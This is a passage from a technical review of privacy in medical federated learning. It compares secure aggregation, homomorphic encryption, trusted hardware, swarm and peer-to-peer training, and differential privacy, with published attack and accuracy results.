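In a larger federation, hospitals can do the same by colluding. If A and B pool their values, they can subtract 5 and 2 from 15 and learn that C holds 8. The masks don't prevent this because the attack uses only the correct total. Pasquini and colleagues also describe a version that needs just two colluding parties, however many others take part. Both collect a secure sum in the same round, but one pretends that the target has dropped out. The difference between the two sums is the target's update. This works in a network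 without a central combiner, where every participant collects its own sum.

Even when nobody can isolate an update, the sum may contain information about individual patients. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes this risk in a federation that combines summaries of immune cells. Secure aggregation hides each site's message but does not limit what the released result reveals about a donor, so the researchers tested the result separately with membership inference.

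Secure aggregation can at least hide which participant a record came from. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a federation of pharmaceutical companies in which a participant could learn that some company had trained on a particular sample, but not which one, provided that every company took part in every round. This protects drug companies more than it would protect patients, since knowing that a patient's record was used in training can reveal a diagnosis, and the patient's address may suggest the hospital.

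Requiring every hospital to train in every round leaves an attacker little to compare, whereas changes in membership let the attacker compare sums from different groups of hospitals. Several attacks use many rounds to separate one participant's contribution from the rest. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) reports that recovering a few selected features of a participant's updates gives more accurate membership inference than trying to recover the whole update.

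Hiding the updates has a drawback for the members too. The drug discovery federation found that this makes it harder to measure how useful each participant's contribution is. A consortium that wants to reward members for what they contribute would need another way to measure it.

### A different model for each hospital

A malicious combiner can get around secure aggregation by controlling what the hospitals put into the sum. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that it can do this by sending different weights to different participants in the same round.

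Suppose hospitals A, B and C would normally send updates of 5, 2 and 8, and the combiner is being used to learn C's. It sends C the correct model but sends A and B an altered one whose gradient is zero for every patient. For example, if all the neurons in one layer always output zero, no gradient passes back through that layer. Training at A and B then leaves the affected weights unchanged, so both return updates of 0. The masks still cancel, and the total is 0 + 0 + 8 = 8.

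Adding more hospitals does not protect the target, because the combiner can send the altered model to all the others. Extra local training steps do not protect it either, because weights with a zero gradient do not change.

This attack does not contradict the 2017 paper, which proved its protocol secure against both honest-but-curious and malicious combiners. The proof concerns whether the masked messages reveal more than their sum, and it assumes that the combiner cannot influence the participants' inputs. In federated averaging, however, those inputs depend on the model the combiner sent.

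The targeted hospital is unlikely to notice the attack, because it receives an ordinary model. The other hospitals could notice that their gradients had collapsed, which is one of the checks that Carletti and colleagues tested. A second attack in the 2021 paper is harder to detect because it suppresses the other hospitals' gradients for only a few weights, perhaps two out of millions. The combiner adjusts the target's model so that those weights change only if the target's training data have a chosen property, such as containing a particular patient's record.

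*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends checking that every participant received the same model. Hospitals could do this by comparing a short fingerprint of the weights before each round, which would take almost no time. The comparison would not detect a combiner that sent the same altered model to everyone, so the hospitals would also need to verify each average.

### Averaging encrypted weights

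Homomorphic encryption lets the combiner add numbers that it cannot read. The hospitals encrypt their weights, the combiner adds the encrypted values, and someone with the secret key decrypts only the result.

A common choice is the Paillier scheme, which turns multiplication of encrypted values into addition of the originals. A toy version uses the public number 35. To encrypt a value m, a hospital picks a random number r and calculates

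(1 + 35m) × r³⁵

It then divides by 1,225 (35²) and keeps the remainder. If A, B and C pick 2, 3 and 4 as their random numbers, their values of 5, 2 and 8 become 718, 222 and 394. The combiner multiplies these three numbers, divides by 1,225 and keeps the remainder, 1,174.

To decrypt 1,174, the key holder raises it to the 12th power, divides by 1,225 and again keeps the remainder, 176. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 35 gives 5, and multiplying by 3 gives the correct total, 15. The 12 and the 3 come from the prime factors of 35, which are 5 and 7. Anyone can factor 35, but real systems use a number with hundreds of digits, which only the key's creator is supposed to be able to factor. The random numbers make the same value look different each time, so the combiner cannot test guesses.

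Encryption protects hospitals' updates from the combiner only if the combiner doesn't have the key. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) describes two alternatives, one of which gives every participant the same secret key. This is relatively efficient, but any hospital that obtains another's encrypted update can read it. If the combiner's server is inside a member hospital, that hospital has both the updates and the key.

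The other alternative is for the participants to create the key jointly, with each holding only a part, so that they must cooperate to decrypt anything. According to the 2022 paper, the extra work makes this impractical for large-scale training. That objection is weaker for five hospitals than for thousands of phones, although training stops if too many key holders are offline.

With either arrangement, the combiner doesn't need to see even the average, which secure aggregation normally reveals to it. But it could still cheat, for example by returning C's encrypted 8 as the total, which would lead the other hospitals to decrypt C's value. They would need proof that the sum is correct before decrypting it, such as the fingerprints described in the previous section.

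Encryption also makes the weights much larger. With a public number of 2,048 bits, each encrypted value takes 4,096 bits, compared with 32 for an ordinary weight. A network with ten million weights would grow from 40 megabytes to about 5 gigabytes, and each hospital would send and receive that much every round. If one encryption took five milliseconds, encrypting the whole network on a single processor core would take about 14 hours.

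Packing several weights into each encrypted value reduces both the size of the encrypted network and the time needed to encrypt it. If 50 weights fit into one value, the same network takes up about 100 megabytes and takes about 17 minutes to encrypt. These are estimates for one simple scheme, and the sizes and times differ for newer schemes.

Training a whole network on encrypted data is far more demanding than averaging. Pasquini and colleagues judged in 2021 that even the best methods for such training were too slow to use. In federated averaging, each hospital trains on its own unencrypted records, so the combiner only has to add the hospitals' updates together.

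### Protected hardware and how a hospital checks it

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, and the glioblastoma federation ran its averaging in one. The combiner's operator provides the computer but should not be able to read the updates or change the averaging.

Foley, Sheller and colleagues (2022), in *OpenFL*, list three properties such hardware must have: it keeps the program's data confidential, prevents anyone from altering the program as it runs, and can prove to a remote computer which program it is running. OpenFL is the open-source federated learning library behind that federation. Several of its developers also worked on Intel's version of this hardware, so they are not neutral judges of it.

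The proof, known as remote attestation, works roughly like this:

1. The hospitals review the averaging program and calculate its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. The server's processor loads the program into the protected area and calculates the fingerprint of what it has loaded.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key whose authenticity the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
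4. Each hospital checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints. If they match, it encrypts its update so that only the program in the protected area can read it.

Unlike secure aggregation, this arrangement lets a program inspect the individual updates without showing them to anyone. The program could take a median or reject an extreme update, which is difficult when updates are masked. Foley and colleagues say that recent hardware can protect large training jobs at close to normal speed, and that existing software can run on it unmodified.

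They recommend using protected hardware at the hospitals as well. The other members could then check that a hospital ran the agreed training program, though not that its records were accurate. In OpenFL, all members also receive the code and the training plan in advance. The combiner can only ask for tasks in that plan, so it cannot send a hospital's computer arbitrary commands.

A hospital can use attestation to check which program is running, but not whether the program is safe. If the approved code has a flaw that leaks updates, its fingerprint will still match. The average also leaves the protected area, and it reveals as much about patients as it would under any other protocol.

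The check depends on the processor's signing key. Someone who extracted that key could sign the fingerprint of the approved program while running a different one, and the hospitals' check would still pass. In October 2025, researchers published WireTap and TEE.fail, two attacks that extracted such keys using a device connected between a server's processor and its memory chips. Intel and AMD, which make the affected processors, say their protections don't cover physical attacks of this kind.

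These attacks require physical access to the machine, so the combiner's own staff pose a greater threat than an intruder on the internet. This is a problem for hospitals that want protection from the combiner. They could ask a separate data-centre company to house the server, but they would then have to trust that company's physical security and employees. Attestation is still useful against remote intruders and administrators without physical access, and it catches honest mistakes, such as installing the wrong version of the program.

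### Taking turns as the combiner

Swarm learning replaces the permanent combiner with a temporary leader from among the members. Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning*, a collaboration that included German research institutes and Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

The members keep a blockchain, a shared record that each member has a copy of, so that none can quietly rewrite it. Only approved organisations can join. Each member downloads the model and trains it on its own records until it is time to synchronise. A program on the blockchain then selects a leader, which merges the members' weights, and all members continue training from the result. The leader can use a plain average, a weighted average or a median, among other rules. Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues used a plain average for most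 of their experiments.

Swarm learning uses the same mathematics as federated averaging and has the same problems with client drift. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* describes it as still having a central server, but one that members elect and that changes during training.

Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues tested the method on four medical tasks. Three used measurements of gene activity in blood, with more than 12,000 samples for leukaemia, 1,999 for tuberculosis and up to 2,400 for COVID-19. The fourth used 95,831 chest X-rays. They divided the data among simulated sites, usually three, and varied the number of patients, the share with the disease and the laboratory technology at each site.

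The swarm models generally did better than the models from individual sites. In the leukaemia tests they matched or nearly matched models trained on pooled data, and in one tuberculosis test they did slightly better. The most realistic test used COVID-19 samples from separate European medical centres. Models trained at one centre could not classify samples from the others, while a swarm model trained on data from six centres could.

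These were simulations, like most of the studies comparing federated and pooled training. All the simulated sites, up to 32 at a time, ran on two servers, so the tests are weak evidence of how well the system works between real hospitals. They also measured accuracy rather than leakage. Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues nevertheless write that swarm learning "completely fulfils local confidentiality regulations by design".

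Swarm learning removes the single point of failure and prevents one organisation from controlling every round. But the leader needs the other members' weights to merge them, and the blockchain does not limit what the leader can learn from those weights. Over many rounds, each hospital may have a turn as an honest-but-curious combiner. The blockchain can record which leader produced an average, but that record does not prove the average is correct. Members could add secure aggregation or noise, and Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues mention differential privacy as a possible extension.

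Later studies have used the same software. *SwarmMAP*, for instance, trained models at three sites to identify cell types, and averaged the models' weights in proportion to the size of each dataset.

### Exchanging weights with peers

Peer-to-peer training has no leader. Each hospital trains its own copy of the model, sends the weights to its neighbours (some or all of the other hospitals), and averages the weights it receives. Information from hospitals that are not neighbours arrives indirectly, over several rounds.

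Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso argue that peer-to-peer training weakens privacy, although its supporters often say it protects privacy because no server receives everything. In ordinary federated averaging, a curious hospital sees only the average, but in a peer-to-peer network it sees its neighbours' individual weights. Many hospitals may therefore have the powers of a combiner.

Having fewer connections does not solve this problem. Suppose five hospitals form a chain, and each averages its weights equally with those of its neighbours. The second hospital's weights count for half of the first hospital's next average. By the time the fifth hospital's contribution reaches the first, it counts for 1/54. Each hospital's copy of the model mostly reflects its own data and that of nearby hospitals, which makes it easier to identify their patients. In tests on small photographs, a curious peer was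 better at membership inference than a curious participant in ordinary federated averaging, until the peers' models converged.

More connections between hospitals spread the information more evenly but let each hospital see more of the others' updates. To recover a neighbour's update, a curious hospital must know the weights that neighbour started from. If it is connected to all of that neighbour's neighbours, it has already received everything that went into those weights and can calculate them exactly. It can then try gradient inversion on the update, as a combiner could.

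A malicious peer can choose another hospital's weights. If hospital C knows that A and B will contribute 5 and 2, it can make A's next average 20 by sending 53, since (5 + 2 + 53)/3 = 20. C can use this method to give A a model designed to leak A's records, then read A's update in the next round. Pasquini and colleagues used this approach to reconstruct photographs from a batch of 64. C needs to see the other contributions before sending its own, although those from the previous round work almost as well.

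Secure aggregation blocks these attacks if every hospital is connected to every other and the parties do not collude. Peer-to-peer training then protects updates about as well as a central combiner with secure aggregation, but each hospital has to communicate as much as a server would. Pasquini and colleagues think this defeats the purpose of peer-to-peer training. The objection is less serious for five hospitals with fast connections, which might accept the extra traffic to avoid depending on one server.

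### The replies, and a newer attack

Two later papers defend peer-to-peer training. Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, used mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They compared what an attacker learns about the other participants' gradients, on average, and ranked four arrangements from most to least leakage:

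1. a curious central server, without secure aggregation
2. a curious peer, without secure aggregation
3. a curious peer, with secure aggregation
4. a central server, with secure aggregation

The first two are equal if every participant is connected to every other, and so are the last two. The proof assumes that the participants' gradients are independent and follow the same normal distribution, an unrealistic assumption for hospitals training the same model on similar diseases. Gradient inversion on small photographs and handwritten digits, with ten participants, gave the same ranking.

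The two sides mostly answer different questions. Ji and colleagues point out that Pasquini and colleagues assumed an honest central server, although hospitals often want a peer-to-peer network because they have no server they trust. But Ji and colleagues measure what one curious party learns, not how many parties could be curious. In a network of ten hospitals with four neighbours each, their formula gives a curious peer 4/9 of the leakage a curious server would get, but each hospital's update goes to four organisations instead of one. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the hospitals distrust the server's operator more than they distrust each other.

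Ji and colleagues also criticise the earlier paper's membership inference attack as unreliable, and show that two such attacks give inconsistent results. This weakens the evidence about membership but does not affect the exact recovery of a neighbour's update, which requires only subtraction.

The other reply, *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024), studies a different training method. Participants exchange quantities that gradually bring their models into agreement, rather than averaging one another's weights. A curious peer learns how a participant's gradient changes between rounds, and the sum of several gradients, but not the gradient itself. For neural networks, this made images harder to reconstruct than with a central server. For logistic regression, the leakage was the same as with a central server,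 and the advantage also disappeared when all but one of the participants colluded. The paper acknowledges that its methods differ too much from those of Pasquini and colleagues for a direct comparison.

Three of the researchers behind these replies have since found a new weakness in peer-to-peer networks with secure aggregation. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) considers sparse networks, where each participant receives a secure sum from a different set of neighbours. If one colluder learns that A + B = 7 and another learns that A + 2B = 9, together they can work out that A is 5 and B is 2. In practice the colluders do not know the multipliers, so the attack uses code-breaking techniques to find them.

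When six participants colluded in networks of ten participants with 20 connections, the attack's list of candidates included all the correct multipliers in 98 of 100 trials. The list averaged about 1,500 candidates, and the attackers needed information about the network's layout to narrow it down. With eight colluders, the list had only about 18. Once the attackers had the right multipliers, they could recover the individual updates and try gradient inversion.

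Six dishonest members out of ten is an extreme assumption for hospitals. The attack also needs at least as many independent sums as there are unknown updates, and it recovers exact updates only in the first round, when everyone knows the starting weights. A federation that connects every hospital to every other would avoid the uneven sums that the attack depends on.

### Where the trust goes

Hospitals trust a conventional combiner to keep updates confidential, calculate the average correctly, make fair choices and stay available. The table shows how each protocol changes this trust when used alone.

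| Protocol | Confidentiality | Correct average | Fair choices | Availability | Whom hospitals trust instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Less trust needed if all hospitals get the same model | No change | No change | No change | Enough other hospitals not to collude |
| Homomorphic encryption | Less trust needed if the combiner has no key | No change | No change | Can also depend on key holders | Whoever holds the key |
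| Trusted execution environment | Less trust needed | Less trust needed | Less trust needed for rules fixed in the code | No change | The chip maker and anyone with physical access |
| Swarm learning | Moves to each leader | Moves to each leader | Less trust needed for rules fixed in advance | Less trust needed | Every member that may lead, and the software's developers |
| Peer-to-peer training | Moves to neighbours | Each hospital calculates its own | Shared among members | Less trust needed | Neighbouring hospitals |

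Fairness changes least, because a protocol can at most enforce choices that the members have already agreed.

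## Differential privacy and its measured cost in accuracy

Even if a protocol hides every hospital's update, the average and the finished model can still reveal who was in the training data. Differential privacy limits how much an attacker can learn from them about any one patient, whatever the attacker already knows. It adds random noise during training, which also makes the model less accurate. In tests on medical data, the loss of accuracy has ranged from almost none to enough to make the model unusable for doctors.

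### What the definition allows

With random noise, training on the same data can end in many different models. Let M be the training procedure, D a dataset, D′ the same dataset without one record, and S any set of possible results. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, give the standard definition. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

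Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair of datasets and every S, and also when D and D′ swap places. In words, including one record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small allowance δ. Researchers usually set δ to about one divided by the number of records. They call ε the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more privacy.

The ratio e^ε is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8. Leaving δ aside, if a result has a 0.01% chance without a patient's record, including the record can raise that chance to at most 0.027% at ε = 1, but to almost 30% at ε = 8. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that the patient was in the data could become at most 73% sure at ε = 1, but up to 99.97% sure at ε = 8.

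A simple survey method reaches the limit set by ε-differential privacy. Each patient answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability p and lies otherwise, which satisfies the definition if p/(1 − p) is at most e^ε. At ε = 1, 73% of the answers can be true. At ε = 2.2, 90% can be true, and *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026) uses this example to show how little a moderate privacy budget can guarantee. At ε = 8, only about one answer in 3,000 has to be false. Training a network usually leaks less than this survey method, but the definition alone does not guarantee that.

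### Clipping and noise, step by step

The usual method changes each training step as follows:

1. The hospital calculates a separate gradient for every record in the batch.
2. It shortens any gradient longer than a chosen limit C without changing its direction. This is called clipping.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total. The typical size of the noise is zC, where z is the noise multiplier.
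4. It divides by the batch size and updates the weights.

Suppose a network has two weights and the clipping limit C is 1. One patient's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8). Another patient's gradient is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, so it is unchanged. In a batch of 100, no patient can move the average by more than 0.01. If the noise multiplier z is 1, the noise in the average also has a typical size of 0.01, which is enough to obscure any one patient's contribution. The noise obscures patterns that many patients share less, because averaging does not shrink them.

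Without clipping, a patient's gradient could be large enough to stand out from any fixed amount of noise. But clipping removes most of the signal from the patients for whom the model is most wrong, and these patients are often unusual.

### How the loss adds up over rounds

An attacker who sees 100 noisy versions of the same number can average them and cut the noise to a tenth. Every step or round therefore uses some of the privacy budget.

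The simplest way to calculate the total is to add up the values of ε, but this overstates the loss. A tighter method uses a different measure, ρ, which also adds up over rounds. Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, use this measure, and note that a ρ of about 1.05 guarantees ε = 8 when δ is 1/100,000. The standard conversion is

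ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

With the same δ, a round with ρ = 0.01 has an ε of 0.69. Over 100 rounds, adding the ε values gives 69, while adding the ρ values gives 1, which converts to an ε of only 7.8. The noise is identical in both cases, so two papers can report very different privacy budgets for the same protection. A per-round budget also means little without the number of rounds.

### One image, one patient or one hospital

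The "one record" in the definition can be an image, a patient or a whole hospital, and papers do not always specify which.

Many imaging studies apply the privacy guarantee to each image rather than each patient. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) advises that this may be appropriate if each person contributed at most one image. If a patient has four X-rays and the privacy budget is 1 per image, the patient's budget is 4, so the limit on the ratio between the probabilities of any result with and without that patient's data rises from 2.7 to about 55. *P3SGD* (2019), a study of networks trained on tissue images, avoids this by comparing datasets that differ in all of one patient's images.

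Protecting a larger unit also protects the smaller ones inside it. *Amplified Patch-Level Differential Privacy for Free via Random Cropping* (2026) makes this point about images and instead protects only a patch, such as the area around a lesion. That can require less noise, but the rest of the scan gets a weaker guarantee.

Protecting a hospital means that nobody can confidently tell from the model whether the hospital took part. This covers all its patients at once. But the membership of a medical federation is often public, which means much of the noise hides information that is already available.

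### Who adds the noise

| Where the noise goes | Who adds it | Can it protect patients from the combiner? |
|---|---|---|
| Every training step | Each hospital | Yes |
| The finished update | Each hospital | Yes |
| The average | The combiner | No, because it has already received the updates |

All three can protect patients from someone who sees only the finished model.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues point out that a hospital has to protect the update it sends, but not necessarily the training itself, to stop the combiner from reconstructing images. It can do this by adding noise to the finished update, which works with any training method. But after many local steps, it is hard to calculate how much one patient could have changed the update, and so how much noise is enough. The hospital can clip the whole update instead, but the noise must then hide the whole hospital's contribution. Adding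 noise at every training step avoids this problem because clipping then limits each patient's effect directly.

If the hospitals add the noise, the limit also holds against a malicious combiner, because it applies whatever weights the combiner sends out. But each hospital needs to run its own clipping and noise software rather than a program that the combiner can change.

Noise does less damage to the model when the combiner adds it than when each hospital adds enough to hide its own update. To hide one hospital's clipped update in an average of ten, the combiner can add noise with a typical size of 0.1zC. If each hospital instead hides its own update with noise of size zC, the average contains noise of about 0.32zC. Secure aggregation allows a compromise in which each hospital adds noise of only 0.32zC, and the average contains the same 0.1zC as when the combiner adds the noise. This works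 only if most hospitals keep their own noise secret, since colluding hospitals could subtract theirs.

### Ten hospitals and ten thousand phones

Jiang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Client-Level Differential Privacy via Adaptive Intermediary in Federated Medical Imaging*, give the noise left in the average when the aim is to hide a whole participant:

σ = zC/N

N is the number of participants. With z = 1, the noise on each weight is 0.1C for ten hospitals and 0.0001C for ten thousand phones.

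The difference matters so much because noise is added to every one of a network's many weights. With a million weights, the whole noise vector is √1,000,000, or 1,000, times as long as the noise on one weight, which makes it 100C for the hospitals and 0.1C for the phones. The average of the clipped updates can never be longer than C, so the hospitals' noise is at least 100 times as long as that average, while the phones' noise can be a tenth as long.

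Jiang and colleagues measured how much differential privacy reduced accuracy in two simulated federations. One used 20 sites to detect bleeding on 25,000 slices from head CT scans, and the other used six to outline the prostate on MRI scans.

| Noise multiplier, bleeding | ε | AUC | Noise multiplier, prostate | ε | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | None | 0.909 | No noise | None | 0.877 |
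| 0.5 | 246 | 0.704 | 0.3 | 597 | 0.414 |
| 1.0 | 72 | 0.680 | 0.5 | 225 | 0.225 |
| 1.5 | 37 | 0.668 | 0.7 | 119 | 0.136 |

Even with budgets in the hundreds, which guarantee almost nothing, both models lost much of their value.

As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues split each hospital's data into subgroups that send separate updates, which increases N. At the largest budgets, this raised the AUC to 0.824 and the Dice score to 0.706. They argue that splitting does not weaken privacy, but the stated budget then covers only one subgroup. If ten hospitals each form four subgroups, the noise in the average falls to a quarter, while a whole hospital can still move the average as far as before. Each hospital is therefore less well hidden, and part of the improvement comes from protecting a subgroup instead of a whole hospital.

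### What the noise costs on medical scans

Protecting individual images reduces accuracy much less, especially with a large dataset. In an early medical demonstration, *End-to-end privacy preserving deep learning on multi-institutional medical imaging*, Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues (2021) combined federated training, secure aggregation and differential privacy to classify children's chest X-rays as normal, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia. A gradient inversion attack could not recover usable images from the protected system. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, say the study was meant to show that the combination works, not to measure the trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

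Their own 2024 study did measure it, on 193,311 chest X-rays from 45,016 patients at one German hospital. The network, first trained on public images, looked for eight findings, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart.

| ε | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| No noise | 0.897 |
| 7.89 | 0.874 |
| 4.71 | 0.869 |
| 2.04 | 0.858 |
| 1.06 | 0.850 |
| 0.29 | 0.831 |

At ε = 7.89 the model lost 0.023, and even at ε = 0.29 it remained fairly accurate. On a second task, detecting pancreatic cancer on 1,625 CT scans, the model with ε = 8 was not significantly worse than the one without noise. Both models trained on pooled data, so any loss came from the noise alone, not from client drift. The researchers clipped the gradient of each X-ray, and the average patient had about four X-rays, so ε for a whole patient would often be several times larger.

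Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024) found in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* that differential privacy reduced accuracy much more on smaller datasets. They trained networks on more than 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images from RadImageNet, about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, and 131 CT scans of the liver. They measured accuracy on the first two datasets with Matthews' correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect ones, and on the liver scans with Dice scores.

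| Budget | RadImageNet, MCC | Skin lesions, MCC | Liver, Dice | Liver tumour, Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 0.650 | 0.156 | 0.428 | 0.010 |
| ε = 8 | 0.688 | 0.375 | 0.747 | 0.030 |
| ε = 32 for RadImageNet, 20 for the others | 0.700 | 0.428 | 0.791 | 0.056 |
| ε = 10¹² for RadImageNet, 10⁹ for the others | 0.708 | 0.520 | 0.912 | 0.297 |
| No noise | 0.718 | 0.517 | 0.916 | 0.284 |

At ε = 1, the RadImageNet model kept about 90% of its score, while the skin lesion model was not far above chance. In a small dataset, each image appears in a larger share of the batches and training usually takes more passes through the data, so the same total privacy budget requires more noise at each step.

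Ziller and colleagues trained their networks from random weights. They avoided pretraining on medical images because information from those could leak too, and they considered ordinary photographs a poor substitute. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues did pretrain, which may be one reason they lost so little accuracy. Hospitals with small datasets would need to find out whether a suitable public pretrained model exists before they choose a privacy budget.

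### Who bears the loss

In the chest X-ray study, small groups of patients generally did not lose the most accuracy, even though noise hides rare patterns more easily than common ones. Patients under 30 had only 4,279 training images, the fewest of any age group, but lost the least accuracy at the strictest privacy budget.

| Age | Training images | AUC, no noise | AUC, ε = 0.29 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
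| Under 30 | 4,279 | 0.916 | 0.865 | 0.052 |
| 30 to 59 | 42,340 | 0.910 | 0.852 | 0.058 |
| 60 to 69 | 36,882 | 0.897 | 0.830 | 0.067 |
| 70 to 79 | 48,864 | 0.887 | 0.817 | 0.071 |
| 80 and over | 21,137 | 0.882 | 0.813 | 0.069 |

The groups with the lowest scores before noise was added tended to lose more. Women, who had about half as many training images as men, lost slightly less than men. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues conclude that the noise did not substantially increase discrimination by age, sex or other illnesses, but that difficult diagnoses and groups seemed to lose more.

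The liver scans fit that description. At ε = 20 the network could still find the liver, with a Dice score of 0.791, but its score for tumours fell from 0.284 to 0.056. A doctor who saw only the average of the two scores might miss how poorly the model did on tumours, the more important task. Neither study tested a small hospital with unusual patients inside a federation, where both the noise and the weighted average could make the model less accurate for those patients.

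### Noise and encryption compared on the same patients

In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption*, Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026) compared pooled training with three kinds of federated averaging: plain, with added noise, and with encrypted updates. They used health records from about 660,000 people in Sweden to predict heart attacks and heart failure over the next four years. They divided the records among four sites to match the populations of four counties. They first simulated the training, then ran it on separately managed computers.

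| Training | AUC, neural network | AUC, logistic regression | Future cases found, neural network | Future cases found, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.672 | 0.670 | 16.6% | 20.5% |
| Plain federated | 0.680 | 0.663 | 18.4% | 20.4% |
| Encrypted | 0.686 | 0.664 | 19.0% | 20.5% |
| Noisy | 0.657 | 0.623 | 7.9% | 1.8% |

Encryption did not reduce accuracy. The noise added for differential privacy lowered the neural network's AUC by only 0.023, but the network then identified less than half as many of the people who later developed heart disease. With noise, logistic regression identified almost none of them. Reporting AUC alone would have hidden much of this loss, although a lower classification threshold might have recovered some of the missed cases.

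The privacy budgets in the study are hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues set ε to 1 for the neural network and 10,000 for logistic regression. As in the COVID-19 federation EXAM, each site sent only its larger weight changes, but it also added noise, both when choosing the changes and to their values. The stated ε controls only the noise in the choice, and a separate setting controls the noise on the values, so ε is not a complete budget even for one round. If the full budget for each round were 1, simple addition over the 250 training rounds would give a total of 250.

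Sharma and colleagues prefer encryption for this task because it preserved accuracy. Unlike noise, though, encryption does not limit what the finished model reveals. They left combining the two for later work.

They also attribute the extra computing time to encryption. The neural network took 10.5 hours with plain averaging and 17.7 hours with encryption, but the noisy version also took 17.4 hours. Encrypting and decrypting took about 0.02 seconds per round, or five seconds over the whole run, so they cannot explain most of the seven extra hours.

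### Brain lesions and sepsis

Two other federated studies from 2026 report privacy budgets that rest on estimates, although they look like formal guarantees. In *Similarity Weighted Aggregation with Global Differential Privacy for Federated Brain Lesion Segmentation*, Khan, Lehtonen and colleagues (2026) simulated 33 hospitals with 1,251 brain tumour patients. A trusted combiner added noise intended to hide any one hospital's contribution. Without noise, the Dice scores for three parts of the tumour were 0.669, 0.685 and 0.790. With a budget of 1 per round, they fell to 0.636, 0.531 and 0.527. The paper is inconsistent about which score belongs to which part. Khan and colleagues describe the losses as roughly 10 to 15 percentage points, but the largest is 26. With a budget of 10 per round, the scores were slightly higher than without noise.

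They give total budgets of 20 and 200 for the 20 rounds, but these cover only one block of the network's weights. They also estimated how far one hospital could change the average instead of proving a limit. The usual formula for the noise, which they adopted, is

σ = (Δ/ε)√(2 ln(1.25/δ))

where Δ is the largest change that one hospital can cause. With their clipping limit of 100 and six hospitals in each round, Δ would be about 17, which gives noise of about 8 on each weight even at ε = 10. Most weights in a network are well below 1, so that much noise should have wrecked the model. Either the noise was much smaller in practice or it did not reach the whole network. The near-perfect scores at ε = 10 are therefore weak evidence that hospital-level protection is affordable.

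*Federated Learning for Multi-Center Sepsis Early Prediction with Privacy-Preserving* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss of accuracy from privacy protection. The study used records from 648 surgical patients at three Chinese hospitals and added noise to each hospital's update. The AUC was 0.890 without noise, 0.792 at ε = 10, 0.682 at ε = 5 and 0.638 at ε = 1. The smallest hospital had 24 training patients, all of whom had sepsis.

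These budgets are not formal guarantees either, because Tian and colleagues did not clip the updates. They estimated one patient's influence by dividing the size of the hospital's update by the square root of its number of patients, but an unusual patient could have more influence than that. They also added noise in every round, so the total budgets would be larger than the figures they report.

Tian and colleagues tested the system by having an attacker use the weights to estimate whether each patient had sepsis. Without noise, the estimates were wrong by 0.23 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, which they interpret as strong resistance to the attack. But the attacker did better than someone answering "no sepsis" every time, who would have been wrong by about 0.3. With noise, the errors rose to between 0.45 and 0.63. Since any working sepsis model can make such estimates, this test mostly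 measured how well the model predicted sepsis.

*Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review of eye-care research, asks authors to report both the privacy budget and the loss of accuracy. These studies suggest that readers also need to know the unit of privacy, the number of training rounds and how the researchers limited each record's influence.

### Whether a budget of a billion protects anyone

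Ziller and colleagues argue that hospitals should use differential privacy even with budgets that most specialists would call meaningless. They simulated a malicious combiner that could choose the network and make a hospital train on one image at a time. They counted an image as recovered if it scored above 80% on a standard measure of similarity. Without noise, the combiner recovered nearly every image. With ε at a billion for the skin and liver data, or a trillion for RadImageNet, it recovered none. Accuracy at these budgets was about the same as without noise, as the table of their results shows. They conclude that it is negligent to train on sensitive data without any differential privacy.

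The formal guarantee at such budgets is empty. Ziller and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the share of images that the strongest possible attacker could identify:

| Budget | RadImageNet | Skin lesions | Liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 8 | 0.04% | 1.2% | 18% |
| ε = 32 for RadImageNet, 20 for the others | 13% | 22% | 74% |
| ε = 10¹² for RadImageNet, 10⁹ for the others | 100% | 100% | 100% |

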